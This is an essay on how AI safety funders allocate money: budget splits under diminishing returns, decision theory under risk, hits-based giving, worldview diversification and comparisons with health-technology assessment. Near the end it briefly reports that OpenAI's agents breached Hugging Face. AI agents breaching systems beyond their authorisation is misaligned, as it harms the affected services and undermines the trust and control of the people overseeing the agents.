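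He also asks how much risk the company would add by committing to a fixed division of its computing before anyone knows how safety research works. He tests 13 possibilities and compares each result with the best fixed division for someone who knew which possibility was true. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't also make AI more capable, committing early adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the risk. In the other three, it can add as much as 5.9 points. When safety work also speeds up capabilities, customers lose less, so the company could have done more safety research than it had committed to. The total risk can still be large when committing early adds little to it. If the danger continues after the 18 months, the chance of catastrophe under one of these fixed divisions is over 99%.

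This result is about how much to spend on safety as a whole, so a pilot could still help a funder choose between a filter and a group of mathematicians. The result also suggests checking early whether a large research programme advances capabilities. In Gan's model, finding this out removes the largest loss from committing early, while finding out whether safety research has low productivity doesn't reduce that loss. Coefficient could ask at an early review whether Resolution's theory of learning is also making models cheaper to train.

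## Splitting a budget under diminishing returns and different attitudes to risk

The funder with $50 million had to choose between a safeguard and a research programme. A larger funder can pay for some of each and has to decide how much each should get. It shouldn't give everything to the higher-ranked one, because returns diminish. The best projects get money first, and each further million goes to something a little worse.

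If another $1 million would do more good in safeguards than the last $1 million is doing in research, the funder should move that $1 million from research to safeguards. It should keep moving money until the last dollar does equal good in both, or until the better use has the whole budget.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a funder has $100 million and spends *x* million on safeguards and *y* million on research. The benefits are

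**safeguards: 40 ln(1 + *x*/10)**

**research, on average: 60 ln(1 + *y*/40)**

where ln is the natural logarithm, which rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly. One more million adds about 40/(10 + *x*) units of benefit in safeguards and 60/(40 + *y*) in research. The first million is therefore worth about 4 units in safeguards and only 1.5 in research, and a funder with less than about $17 million should spend all of it on safeguards. Beyond that point, research starts to get a share.

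With $100 million, the two expressions are equal when *x* and *y* are both 50, and another $1 million would add 0.67 units whether it went to safeguards or research. The even split produces 120 units, compared with 96 if safeguards get everything and 75 if research gets everything. The table shows how the best split changes with the assumptions.

| Assumption | Safeguards | Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
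| As above | $50 million | $50 million |
| Research is half as promising | $76 million | $24 million |
| Research is twice as promising | $27.5 million | $72.5 million |
| Other funders already give research $50 million | $70 million | $30 million |
| Companies would spend $50 million on the safeguards anyway | $20 million | $80 million |

If speculative research is half or twice as promising as the funder thinks, an even split still achieves more than 95% of what the best split would. But research should get nothing if it is less than about a quarter as promising as the funder thinks, and everything if it is more than about nine times as promising. Plausible estimates for the mathematicians' grant differed by a factor of several hundred, so reasonable people could defend giving research nothing or everything. A funder that cares only about expected benefit can average those estimates instead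 of picking one.

Nobody has measured these curves for AI safety. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made a rough guess for causes such as AI risk and farm animal welfare in *Worldview Diversification* (2016). He thought that beyond tens of millions of dollars a year, ten times the money would do only about twice the good. Returns diminish more slowly in the example, where going from $10 million to $100 million multiplies the benefit by 3.5 for safeguards and 5.6 for research.

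### What others would pay for anyway

In the last two rows of the table, the funder takes other funders' spending into account. It works out the best split of everyone's money together, then spends its own share to reach that split. In both rows, the whole field has $150 million and ends up with $70 million for safeguards and $80 million for research.

An important input is how much AI companies spend on their own safeguards, which they don't publish. They have commercial reasons to pay for a filter, which protects their customers and their reputation, but less reason to pay for a theorem that every competitor could use for free. This is a reason for outside funders to favour research, or safeguards that AI companies have little reason to buy, such as DNA order screening.

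Companies may also cut their own spending on safeguards when the funder pays for them. Suppose they would otherwise spend $50 million, but cut that by a dollar for every dollar the funder puts in. The funder's $20 million for safeguards then adds nothing to total spending on them, and the funder would do better to give research the full $100 million. The 20/80 split is about 2 units better than giving research everything if the companies don't cut back, and about 9 units worse if they do. The funder should therefore choose 20/80 over research alone only if it is at least 80% confident that they won't cut back.

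Philanthropists can do the same to each other. Sempere warns that using other funders as a benchmark can turn into a game of chicken, in which each presumably holds back, hoping another will pay.

A small donor's choice is easier because its gift doesn't change the returns. If the rest of the field has put $90 million into safeguards and $10 million into research, the next million is worth 0.4 units in safeguards and 1.2 in research, so a donor with $1 million should give it all to research. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, argues that in simple cases like this, donors do the most expected good by choosing one charity.

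Some grantmakers do specialise this much. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence* describes a strategy focused narrowly on work that might delay or avert an unaligned superintelligence. Such a narrow focus can be sensible for one fund even if it would be a mistake for the whole field.

### Limits on people, computing and time

The formula assumes that research can always use more money. Suppose there are only enough good theorists to use $30 million. The best available split is then $70 million for safeguards and $30 million for research, which produces about 117 units of good, slightly less than the original 120. An extra $1 million would produce 0.86 units in research and 0.5 in safeguards. Spending $1 million on training would therefore be worthwhile if it made room for at least another $1.4 million of good research.

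Computing can set a similar limit, particularly for researchers who need to experiment on models that only the largest companies can run.

Grantmakers are also scarce. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) estimated that perhaps 30 to 60 people worldwide do this work and expected them soon to direct more than $1 billion a year, which would be $17 million to $33 million each. If a $10 million filter takes a week to assess and ten $1 million research grants take ten weeks, the funder should compare benefit per week of staff time as well as benefit per dollar.

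More staff might not solve this. Peter Favaloro, who worked on technical safety grants at Open Philanthropy before its recent growth, wrote that a shortage of grantmakers had held back its spending. But Favaloro also wrote that when the team looked for excellent, ready-to-fund projects it was missing, it was somewhat surprised by how few it found.

### Work that does both jobs

The formula also treats safeguards and research as separate purchases, but some safeguards will still work on future systems, and some research helps with present ones. Open Philanthropy (2025) listed 21 areas in its call for technical safety research and starred those it was most eager to fund, including one on jailbreaks and unintentional misalignment. Jailbreaks are a problem for today's chatbots, but a method that makes models reliably resist manipulation could matter much more later.

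If every dollar spent on safeguards also has the same effect as 25 cents spent on research, the best split moves from 50/50 to 69% for safeguards and 31% for research. If instead every research dollar also has the same effect as 25 cents spent on safeguards, the best split moves to 28/72. If both are true, the best split is 47/53, and an even split is almost exactly as good.

A funder therefore needs to know which kind of work carries over more, and this will vary by project. A classifier trained to recognise today's attacks may be useless against a system that can evade it, whereas practice in monitoring AI agents might carry over quite well. Resolution's theory of learning could improve the next generation of models even if it never yields a guarantee.

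Overlap can also mean that both kinds of work prevent the same harm, in which case the formula counts that benefit twice.

### Attitudes to risk

So far only the average benefit has counted. Suppose the research has a 10% chance of producing 600 ln(1 + *y*/40) units and otherwise produces nothing. Its average benefit is the same as before, but an even split now gives the funder a 90% chance of 72 units in total and a 10% chance of 558. Funders who agree on these numbers may still disagree about whether that is a good gamble.

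| What the funder wants | Safeguards | Research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The highest average benefit | $50 million | $50 million |
| To avoid the worst outcomes for the world | $27.5 million | $72.5 million |
| To be fairly sure of making a difference | $75 million | $25 million |
| To avoid relying on unknown chances of success | $72 million | $28 million |
| To keep its greatest possible regret small | $21 million | $79 million |

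These splits depend on how we model each attitude, and the direction of each shift is more reliable than the exact figures. The attitudes in the second and third rows could both be called "risk aversion", but they move money in opposite directions.

### Why a public payer might ignore risk

Claxton's rule that health services should use whichever treatment has the highest expected benefit assumes that the payer is risk-neutral. The best-known argument for that assumption is in *Uncertainty and the Evaluation of Public Investment Decisions* (1970), where the economists Arrow and Lind argued that a government can spread a project's risk so thinly across its taxpayers that the total cost of bearing it almost disappears.

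Suppose a project is equally likely to gain or lose $1 billion. If a million taxpayers share it, each stands to gain or lose $1,000. A moderately cautious person who lives on $50,000 a year might pay $20 to avoid that risk, or $20 million in total. With 100 million taxpayers, each stands to gain or lose $10 and would pay about a fifth of a cent to avoid it, or only $200,000 in total. Gardner (1979), in *The Arrow-Lind Theorem in a Continuum Economy*, quotes Arrow and Lind's conclusion that the government should then "ignore uncertainty in evaluating public investments".

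The argument holds only if each person's share of the risk shrinks as the population grows. In *A Note on the Arrow-Lind Theorem* (1977), Foldes and Rees pointed out that this isn't true of public goods, because each person gets the full benefit rather than a share of it. Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good. If everyone might die, each person faces the full loss however large the population is, so the total loss grows with the population.

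The project's returns must also be independent of the rest of the economy. *Welfare cost of ignoring the beta* notes that Arrow and Lind stated this condition themselves, and argues that the vast majority of projects don't meet it because they pay off most when the economy is doing well. *The relevance and the limits of the Arrow-Lind Theorem* argues that a misreading of the theorem made risky public projects look better than they were, and so helped expand the public sector in several Western countries.

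BITRE, the Australian government's transport research bureau, found that the adjustment for risk in a typical public project is very small compared with the other errors in a cost-benefit analysis. But it recommends an explicit adjustment when a project has a large effect on the welfare of a few people. The case for adjusting is even stronger for a catastrophe, which has a large effect on everyone.

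For AI safety, the adjustment also goes the other way. Safety work, like insurance, is most useful when things would otherwise go very badly, whereas a new railway is most useful in a boom. If a disaster halved everyone's income, an extra $1,000 would be worth about four times as much to the person in the example as it is now. A public payer that accounts for risk should therefore value protection against catastrophe at more than its average benefit.

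### Aversion to catastrophe

One way to model this caution is to square the probability of a good outcome before multiplying it by the outcome's value. Suppose humanity has a 90% chance of surviving. A cautious funder gives survival a weight of 0.81 instead of 0.9. If research raises the chance by 0.01 percentage points, the weight rises by 0.00018, so the research counts for 1.8 times as much as it would for a funder who considers only average benefit. A safeguard that helps only if humanity survives counts for 0.9 times as much. The value of research relative to safeguards therefore doubles, which gives the 27.5/72.5 split.

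The result reverses if the safeguards prevent extinction and the research mainly makes good futures better. Caution also doesn't strengthen the case for research that is more likely to cause a catastrophe than to prevent one, because a cautious funder gives extra weight to the harm too.

Martin and Pindyck (2015) argue in *Averting Catastrophes* that society can't judge policies against different catastrophes one at a time. Suppose AI and engineered pandemics each have an independent 50% chance of killing everyone. The chance of surviving both is 25%. Removing either danger raises that chance by 25 percentage points, and then removing the other raises it by another 50. Each kind of protection is worth more when the other is in place, which is a reason to fund both if a funder can make real progress on both.

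### Tiny chances of enormous benefits

Maximising expected benefit can lead to counterintuitive choices. Wilkinson (2020), in *In defense of fanaticism*, imagines a donor with $2,000 who could either save one person from malaria with certainty or fund research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future, so its expected value is higher even if the chance of success is one in 10^100.

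Philosophers call this fanaticism. It holds that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, having that probability of a large enough benefit is better. Most people find that absurd, and Wilkinson admits to sharing the intuition, but the alternatives are also hard to accept.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a dying person who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. The next swap offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each swap looks like a good deal because it multiplies the prize by ten and lowers the chance of success by only 0.1%. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is worth 10^50,000 years, but the chance that it works is less than one in 10^21, and the person dies that night.

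A theory is reckless if it implies that every swap is worth making, and timid if it implies that the swaps stop being worth making at some point, because no prize at that point, however large, would justify a tiny extra risk. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first.

Timid theories can make a choice depend on facts that seem irrelevant to it. Suppose extra value counts for less as the total value in the world approaches some limit. A funder would then need to know how much value already exists, including how well people lived in ancient Egypt, before choosing a grant. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, also concludes that the intuitions against fanaticism cannot be maintained in full generality.

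Wilkinson doubts that those intuitions deserve much trust. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when it had a 1 in 1,000,000 chance. In another, many people thought an operation with a 1% risk of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

However, reckless theories have serious problems of their own. Beckstead and Thomas show that these theories conflict with very plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another. Reckless theories also rank any chance of an infinite benefit above every finite benefit. Following one might lead a funder away from AI safety to whichever project had the largest conceivable payoff, such as a proposal to build infinitely many happy minds.

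Funders can often avoid this dispute because the probabilities in AI safety are usually much larger. In the middle case, the mathematicians' grant had about a one in 100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Few people call it fanatical to wear a seat belt on a short drive, even though the chance that it will save the driver's life is much smaller than that.

The more serious difficulty for a funder who wants to ignore small chances is deciding what to count as one gamble. If it ignores anything below one in a million, it will reject a grant with a one in ten million chance of preventing a catastrophe. But 10,000 such grants could together have a one in 1,000 chance, so the funder would reject every grant if it assessed them separately and approve them all if it assessed them as one programme.

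A large enough benefit can still send the whole budget to one option. In the $100 million example, research gets everything once it is more than about nine times as good as the filter. It was about 27 times as good when the earlier calculation counted a thousand years of future generations without discounting. A funder who finds that result suspicious should check the inputs before adopting a new theory of decision-making, because a moderate error in the probability or the discount rate could easily produce it.

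### Wanting to be sure of making a difference

Many donors dislike long shots because they don't want their money to achieve nothing. One way to model this is to maximise the average square root of the funder's own benefit, so that 400 units count only twice as much as 100. The best split is then about 75/25.

Hilary Greaves, a philosopher at Oxford, told 80,000 Hours that people who want to be confident that they themselves made a difference should stay away from extinction risk, because one person's contribution has only a tiny chance of changing whether humanity goes extinct early. She distinguishes this attitude from ordinary risk aversion, which concerns how well the world goes rather than who improved it.

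Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, argue that a benevolent person would care about the world and not about their own part in it. They describe a man who hopes a landslide is severe rather than mild because he would then save six people instead of two, even though 14 people would still die instead of one.

Under uncertainty, this attitude can lead to worse choices as well as odd wishes. Suppose that if a funder does nothing, either 10 or 20 people will survive a disaster, with equal probability. Option A saves one more person in either case, so 11 or 21 survive. Option B saves 12 more people in the first case but causes eight more deaths in the second, so 22 or 12 survive. B is better for the world because it gives equal chances of 12 or 22 survivors, rather than 11 or 21. But compared with doing nothing, A is certain to save one more person,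 while B could save 12 more or lose eight, so a funder who wants to be sure of doing good may choose A. Greaves and colleagues call this a violation of stochastic dominance.

When many funders are each cautious about their own record, their combined result can also be worse. Suppose 1,000 funders can each save one life for certain or take a 1% chance of saving 200. If they all choose certainty, they save 1,000 people. If they all take the gamble and the outcomes are independent, they save 2,000 on average, with about a 93% chance of saving more than 1,000.

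AI safety funders are in a similar position if their projects can succeed independently. If all the projects rely on the same mistaken theory, they will fail together, and their risks won't average out.

Defenders of difference-making have tried to repair the view, but according to *Better difference-making views*, most of the repaired versions could support risky bets even more than risk neutrality does. Greaves and colleagues also leave open whether people may want to make a difference for some other reason, such as having a meaningful life. That reason is a better justification for an individual donor than for a foundation with $100 million.

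### Unknown probabilities and regret

Some people will accept a known 10% chance but not a chance that could be anywhere from 1% to 19%, even though the average is the same. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. A funder could account for it by giving three quarters of the weight to the most pessimistic estimate and a quarter to the most optimistic. This gives the research an effective 5.5% chance of success, and the best split is then 72/28.

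Treating the safeguards' benefit as known would bias that comparison against research, because nobody knows how many blocked attackers give up. If the safeguards might achieve between 0.5 and 1.5 times their estimated benefit, and the funder applies the same caution to that range, the split moves back to 61/39.

Pessimism about the research favours safeguards, but pessimism about how dangerous AI is favours research. Suppose a funder is unsure about the danger and plans for a 35% chance that the problem is real instead of 10%. The research becomes 3.5 times as valuable, and the split is 14/86. Greaves and colleagues think aversion to ambiguity about the difference one makes can also be collectively self-defeating.

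Another approach, which decision theorists call minimax regret, needs no probabilities. A funder's regret is the gap between what it achieved and the most it could have achieved if it had known the outcome in advance. The rule chooses the split with the smallest maximum regret. The most the funder could achieve is 96 units if the research fails, by spending everything on safeguards, and 752 if it succeeds, by spending everything on research. An even split leaves a regret of 24 units if the research fails and 193 if it succeeds. Spending 21% on safeguards and 79% on research leaves a regret of 51 in both cases, and no other split has a smaller maximum.

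Minimax regret favours research here because the funder would regret missing a huge success more than wasting its money. But the rule gives the same answer whether the chance of success is 10% or one in a billion, and it depends heavily on which outcomes the funder lists. If success would produce only a fifth as much, the split becomes 61/39. Anyone could shift money towards their favourite project by inventing a bigger best case, so the rule is more useful for checking a decision than for making one.

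### Hits-based giving

Coefficient Giving uses a simpler working rule, which is to compare grants by expected value. Its *Hits-Based Giving* treats a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths as exactly as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. When Karnofsky introduced the approach in 2016, the organization, then called Open Philanthropy, said it would support even work that was more than 90% likely to fail if the expected value was high enough.

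The main argument for funding risky projects is historical. The Rockefeller Foundation's agricultural research led to the Green Revolution, which people now credit with saving about a billion lives, and Katharine McCormick funded the research that led to the contraceptive pill. One such success could make up for many failures. Philanthropists are also freer to take these risks than governments, which have to justify their spending to voters.

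Karnofsky concluded that a funder looking for hits shouldn't require strong evidence, defer to experts or insist on being able to justify every grant in writing. He accepted that this approach carries a real risk of overconfidence, and that grantmakers may end up in an echo chamber with friends who share their views. Coefficient tries to limit these dangers by recording forecasts for its grants and checking them later.

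Famous successes don't show how often such bets succeed, because people rarely write histories of the failures. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* proposed a study to measure how often they do and offered $1,500 to anyone who carried it out. *High risk high reward philanthropy* reports that in the best venture funds, about 20% of deals produce 90% of the returns. But venture capital is an imperfect comparison, because investors eventually learn which deals those were, while a funder of AI safety may never know whether its grant prevented a catastrophe.

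Making many bets may not provide much protection either. If 50 projects each have an independent 10% chance of success, the chance that all of them fail is about 0.5%. But if all of them can succeed only when alignment is reasonably easy, and there is an even chance that it isn't, the chance that they all fail is more than 50%.

Coefficient's current version is more cautious than the 2016 one. Coefficient now says its models and intuitions are probably too optimistic more often than too pessimistic, which can be a practical reason to choose a safer grant even when a riskier one has a higher estimated value. This is a sensible approach, similar to correcting for noisy estimates by moving surprisingly high ones closer to the average. It supports moving money towards safeguards even if the funder has no aversion to risk itself.

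### Worldview diversification

Coefficient Giving's other rule is to divide large sums among several worldviews, or broad sets of assumptions about what matters and how to achieve it. Its *Worldview Diversification* lists four, centred on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific progress, and animals.

Diminishing returns are part of the case for splitting a budget. Karnofsky imagined ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. If ten times the money does only twice the good, putting everything into the best one achieves 10 units, while spreading the money evenly achieves 5 + 9 = 14. But he accepted that this argument fails when one worldview is better by orders of magnitude. If ten times the money always does twice the good, the best split between two uses gives the better one about 73% of the money when it is twice as good as the other,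 and about 96% when it is ten times as good.

He also made an argument from fairness. If people with different values had to agree on rules before knowing which of them would be rich, they might agree that whoever got the money should spend some of it on the others' causes, because the rich person would lose relatively little and the others would gain a lot. Coefficient now puts more weight on a related claim, that some worldviews can't be compared on a common scale. It accepts that dividing the money therefore won't maximise impact by any single standard.

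This rule gives less guidance on AI than it seems to. The filter and the mathematicians' work both aim to prevent catastrophes, so a funder could divide its money correctly among Coefficient's four worldviews and still not know how to split the AI share. The rule would help more if the funder applied it to the disagreement within AI safety between people who trust only measured results and people who think only superintelligence matters.

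Sempere (2023) objects in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification* that separate budgets can miss changes that would be improvements under every worldview. Suppose each of those two camps controls $50 million, and a $10 million project to test monitoring methods on today's models is worth 60% as much to each camp as its own best use of $10 million. Neither camp would fund the project alone, but if each paid $5 million, both would be better off because they would get 60% of the value for half the price.

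The camps could find such projects by trading, but Sempere sees trading as a patch on a deeper problem. Sempere's post suggests estimating the relative value of projects in different areas and trying to equalise the value of the last dollar across all of them, and across years. *The train to crazy town* defends dividing money among worldviews. It argues that although putting everything into the option with the best expected value might suit an ideal agent, it is too risky for anyone else.

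Sempere's approach seems better when supporters of safeguards and supporters of research disagree about facts, such as how often blocked attackers give up, because they can at least argue about the same number. It works less well for disagreements about values, such as how much future generations count, where separate budgets are easier to defend. The funder still has to decide how large each budget should be.

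## Who judges the evidence and whose interests count

In the $100 million example, a funder that doubles its estimate of how promising research is moves $22.5 million out of safeguards. No measurement can settle that estimate, so a lot depends on who makes it, who checks it and who can object.

Health systems separate the people who submit evidence from those who judge it. At NICE, a drug's manufacturer submits evidence and a cost-effectiveness model. An independent academic group checks the submission, often reruns the model with different assumptions, and reports where it disagrees. A committee that includes doctors, health economists and lay members then decides what to recommend. Patients and specialists also give evidence, which can cover effects the model leaves out, such as a carer having to give up work.

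NICE publishes the committee's reasons and usually takes comments on a draft if the committee is inclined to reject a technology. The company or a patient group can appeal to a separate panel if it thinks NICE acted unfairly, exceeded its powers or reached an unreasonable conclusion given the evidence. Committee members declare their interests publicly, and a member who owns shares in the company normally sits out the decision. Specialists with ties to the company can give evidence but don't take part in the decision.

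NICE doesn't publish the confidential discounts that companies offer. The foundation would also have to keep some details of its filter secret, because a list of the requests that get through would help attackers. It could still publish its estimates and reasons.

### CGD's comparison with effective altruism

In 2023 CGD found four differences between HTA and the way effective altruists choose what to fund:

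- Effective altruists tend to act as if a treatment is equally cost-effective everywhere, while HTA agencies expect the answer to change with local conditions.
- HTA agencies give more weight to considerations other than cost-effectiveness, such as which groups benefit.
- HTA has a formal stage at which a committee deliberates.
- HTA gives patients and the public a role, whereas effective altruism implicitly focuses on the interests and values of donors.

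The first difference matters for AI safeguards too, since a filter's block rate depends on the model and the attackers.

CGD suggested HTA-like methods in which funders assess options systematically and in context, use several criteria, and involve the people they aim to help. It also proposed an independent working group on how philanthropists should set priorities. CGD expects broader participation to produce better decisions and more trust, but it cites no comparison of decisions made with and without such participation. An AI safety funder could make this comparison by sending a random half of its large proposals to an outside panel and recording how often the panel changed the decision.

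### How AI safety funders decide

Coefficient Giving usually needs only two people to approve a grant. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) consults more people, but one donor, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, makes the final choice. In the main track of SFF's 2026 round, six recommenders advised on $10 million to $20 million.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommenders estimate how much good each applicant would do with more money, and the funder decides how far to follow each recommender. In the 2023 round, the recommenders voted on which topics to discuss and revised their estimates until the last meeting. This is fairly close to how an HTA committee deliberates, except that the recommenders don't have to agree.

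They also have very little time. In *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), one of the six wrote that SFF had told recommenders to expect 30 hours of work, and that they probably hadn't read a single application in full. SFF's organisers replied that recommenders had to skim about 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50. Even if recommenders spent no time skimming the rest or in meetings, 30 hours would allow only 36 minutes for each of the 50. The critic still guessed that SFF's grants probably achieve more than half of what a better system could with the same budget.

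Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, designed a new platform to fix some of these problems. In *Lightcone Commons* (2026), he expected its first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. Evaluators rank projects in the order they would fund them. Funders can follow one or more evaluators, choose projects themselves, or both. When two funders want the same project, they split the cost in proportion to their budgets. On a $300,000 project, a funder with $10 million would pay $200,000 and one with $5 million would pay $100,000.

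Evaluators don't have to look at every application, and they can challenge each other's rankings. Lightcone Commons' *The commons without the tragedy* adds that funders can see records of these debates. But evaluators don't have to explain their rankings, and any explanations they write are hidden from applicants by default, so applicants may never find out that an evaluator misunderstood them. The launch post doesn't mention any way to appeal. Funders and evaluators can choose whether to make their decisions public, according to Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding*.

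One person can hold several roles. Habryka is an evaluator and also selects evaluators, although funders can bring their own. Another evaluator, Caleb Parikh, runs two funds that planned to put about $2 million each into the first round. Evaluators receive 2% of the money they direct, or $60,000 on $3 million. This fee pays for careful work, but it also rewards evaluators for attracting money and not for advising funders to hold it back.

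Some funders publish more. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues reported on 327 grants that the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the two funds Parikh now runs, made between January 2022 and April 2023. Only 52 grantees asked to be left out of the public report. The fund's median response time was 29 days, so a funder can evidently respond fairly quickly and still report most of its grants publicly.

### Whether committees miss unusual projects

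The main objection to an HTA-style committee is that it would be slow and would reject the strange proposals that might matter most. Zvi Mowshowitz, a four-time SFF recommender, makes a similar point about large grantmaking organisations. His *Introducing Lightcone Commons* (2026) predicts that new donors will by default give much of their money to safe, easily understood choices and to bureaucratic, conservative organisations that all make the same mistakes. He thinks they will miss small and weird opportunities.

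Suppose seven people review an unusual proposal, and each has an independent 20% chance of wanting to fund it. A majority will support it about 3% of the time. If each reviewer controls a separate budget, at least one will fund it about 79% of the time.

The same arithmetic applies to a harmful proposal. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing the harm, the project will get funding 79% of the time when reviewers have separate budgets. Lightcone Commons gives evaluators and funders no way to block each other's grants. That seems right for the mathematicians if the worst outcome is wasted money. It is riskier for research that could also make AI more capable, because one enthusiastic funder could impose that risk on everyone.

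Committees aren't the only cause of delay. The table compares several procedures.

| Body | Who makes the final choice | Time to a decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NICE | A committee separate from the analysts | Often most of a year |
| SFF, main track | One donor, advised by six recommenders | About five months after the deadline |
| Lightcone Commons | Each funder | Two months after the deadline in the first round |
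| Coefficient Giving | Usually a lead investigator and one other person | Six weeks for its grant to Resolution |

SFF takes months to decide even though no committee has to agree. It partly makes up for this with faster "speculation grants", which trusted individuals approve, sometimes anonymously. They approved more than $8 million of these grants in April and May 2026. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* promises a final decision within eight weeks on applications to the foundation's $10 million call for work on AI and smaller powers.

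Independent outside review is easier to justify for large grants. A $100,000 review would add 10% to the cost of a $1 million grant but less than 0.1% to Resolution's $160 million. For a grant that large, the review would probably be worth a delay of a few weeks, unless researchers would leave in the meantime.

### People harmed now and people at risk later

Critics also object to who the money is meant to help. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a European nonprofit that investigates the effects of automated systems. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but argues that a focus on superintelligence draws attention and resources away from people whom AI harms today. Its own work covers algorithmic discrimination, election misinformation and the working conditions of people who train AI.

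Loi and colleagues particularly object to expected-value calculations that include future generations. If a calculation multiplies even a 1% chance of extinction by a virtually unlimited number of future lives, no present harm can outweigh the result. They think these calculations are falsely precise because the probabilities come from experts' personal judgements about something unprecedented. They also argue that dignity and basic rights are left out because they are hard to quantify.

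Defenders of safety funding can answer that most of the people at risk are already alive. If an AI catastrophe happened in ten years, more than nine in ten of today's population would still be alive. Jones's model supported large spending on purely selfish grounds, without counting future generations. This answers the objection about unlimited future lives, but it doesn't make the probabilities more reliable.

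Loi and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't require choosing between present and future people. Human rights violations could weaken democracy, which might then fail to coordinate against a later catastrophe. They consider this path to collapse about as plausible as AI misalignment, although they accept that the claim of bias against such paths needs more research. If they are right, some of their own work also reduces long-term risk, and a funder should count that benefit.

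Safety funding takes money from people harmed now only if donors would otherwise have spent it on helping them. Loi and colleagues point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy had directed to AI safety research, but they don't estimate how much of it would otherwise have gone to accountability work. A donor might have spent it on malaria or pandemics. Attention and researchers' time are easier to divert, because officials and journalists can follow only a limited number of issues.

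The foundation's two proposals don't fit neatly into this dispute. The filter is a near-term safeguard, but it mainly protects people from an attack that hasn't happened. Neither proposal would help someone whose disability benefits an automated system has wrongly stopped. A funder that wants to help that person needs a third proposal, and it will probably find one only if it invites different people to apply.

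Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals* does that. Ten philanthropies lead the initiative, which is offering $10 million for US projects in which workers, artists, students and teachers set the agenda. It excludes research-only projects, so the mathematicians couldn't apply. This gives affected people more power than NICE gives patients, who provide evidence on a question that someone else has set. But this method can't easily represent the people a future catastrophe would harm, because they aren't a distinct group with experience to describe.

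### What extra weight for severity would do

HTA can favour people who are badly off within its usual calculation. NICE, for example, gives extra weight to QALYs gained by patients with severe conditions. It measures severity by comparing the health patients can expect under current care with the health people of the same age and sex would normally expect. If patients lose at least 85% of that normal health, or at least 12 QALYs, each QALY they gain counts as 1.2. If they lose at least 95%, or at least 18 QALYs, it counts as 1.7.

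For example, patients who would normally expect 10 QALYs but will get only 1 lose 90% of them, so NICE multiplies their QALY gains by 1.2. A treatment that adds 0.5 QALYs then counts as adding 0.6. At £35,000 per QALY, the most NICE would pay for it rises from £17,500 to £21,000.

Suppose the foundation's third proposal, also for $20 million, would restore benefits to people whom automated systems have wrongly turned down, and would gain them 2,000 QALYs. If these people are ill enough to get the top weight, those QALYs count as 3,400. The earlier estimates for the mathematicians' grant were 0.0001 basis points in the low case and 0.1 in the middle case. At 25.6 million QALYs per basis point, the grant would gain 2,560 QALYs in the low case and 2.56 million in the middle case.

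In the low case, the severity weight switches the decision to the benefits programme. In the middle case, it would have to be above 1,280 to do so. Health systems' weights can settle close decisions, but they are tiny compared with the uncertainty about speculative research.

The foundation would also have to decide whether victims of a possible catastrophe get the extra weight. Someone who would die in it would lose all their remaining health, which would justify a weight of 1.7. But NICE averages over everyone who would receive a treatment. If everyone has a 10% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe, the average person loses only 10% of their remaining health and gets no extra weight. Even at 35%, the average loss is about 11 QALYs, just below the cut-off. NICE's method therefore gives more weight to people who are already very ill than to people who might suddenly die, and defenders of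 safety research could reasonably call that unfair.

A funder could instead give more weight to disadvantaged people. In the earlier comparison, which counted only people alive today, the filter saved 100,000 lives on average and the research saved 80,000. Suppose the funder gives double weight to lives saved among the poorest fifth of the world, and half of the pandemic's victims would come from that group. The filter's total rises to 150,000. Extinction would kill everyone, so only a fifth of the lives saved by the research get double weight, and its total rises to 96,000. The filter's lead grows from 25% to 56%.

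Loi and colleagues probably wouldn't accept either weight as a full answer, since they think a benefit elsewhere can't simply outweigh a violation of basic rights. On that view, a reviewer would ask whether it is acceptable for the filter to read private conversations before counting the lives it saves.

A separate budget is another option. SFF's 2026 round has a Fairness Track of $2 million to $4 million, with its own three recommenders, for work that uses AI to "empower the disempowered". SFF also asked the public to suggest recommenders. A fixed budget keeps this work from losing money to projects with huge estimates, but the funder still decides how large that budget is.

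### When safety money comes from AI companies' success

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations. Stan's example is Redwood Research, which has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. OpenAI brought in Redwood to help investigate after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

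Chen suspects that some funders are heavily exposed to AI companies, including Tallinn and Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor. The two planned to provide about three fifths of the money in Lightcone Commons' first round. If AI shares fell by 80%, a donor with 90% of their wealth in those shares would have 28% of their wealth left, while one with 30% in them would have 76% left.

One person Chen consulted suggested that this might be fine, because safety funding would do much less good in a world where AI had crashed. That makes sense if shares fall because AI progress has stalled. But Chen also raised the possibility of the government shutting down Anthropic in favour of a rival. Anthropic's shares could then be nearly worthless while the danger from AI was as great as before. Funders can reduce this risk by selling some shares early and paying for several years of a grant in advance.

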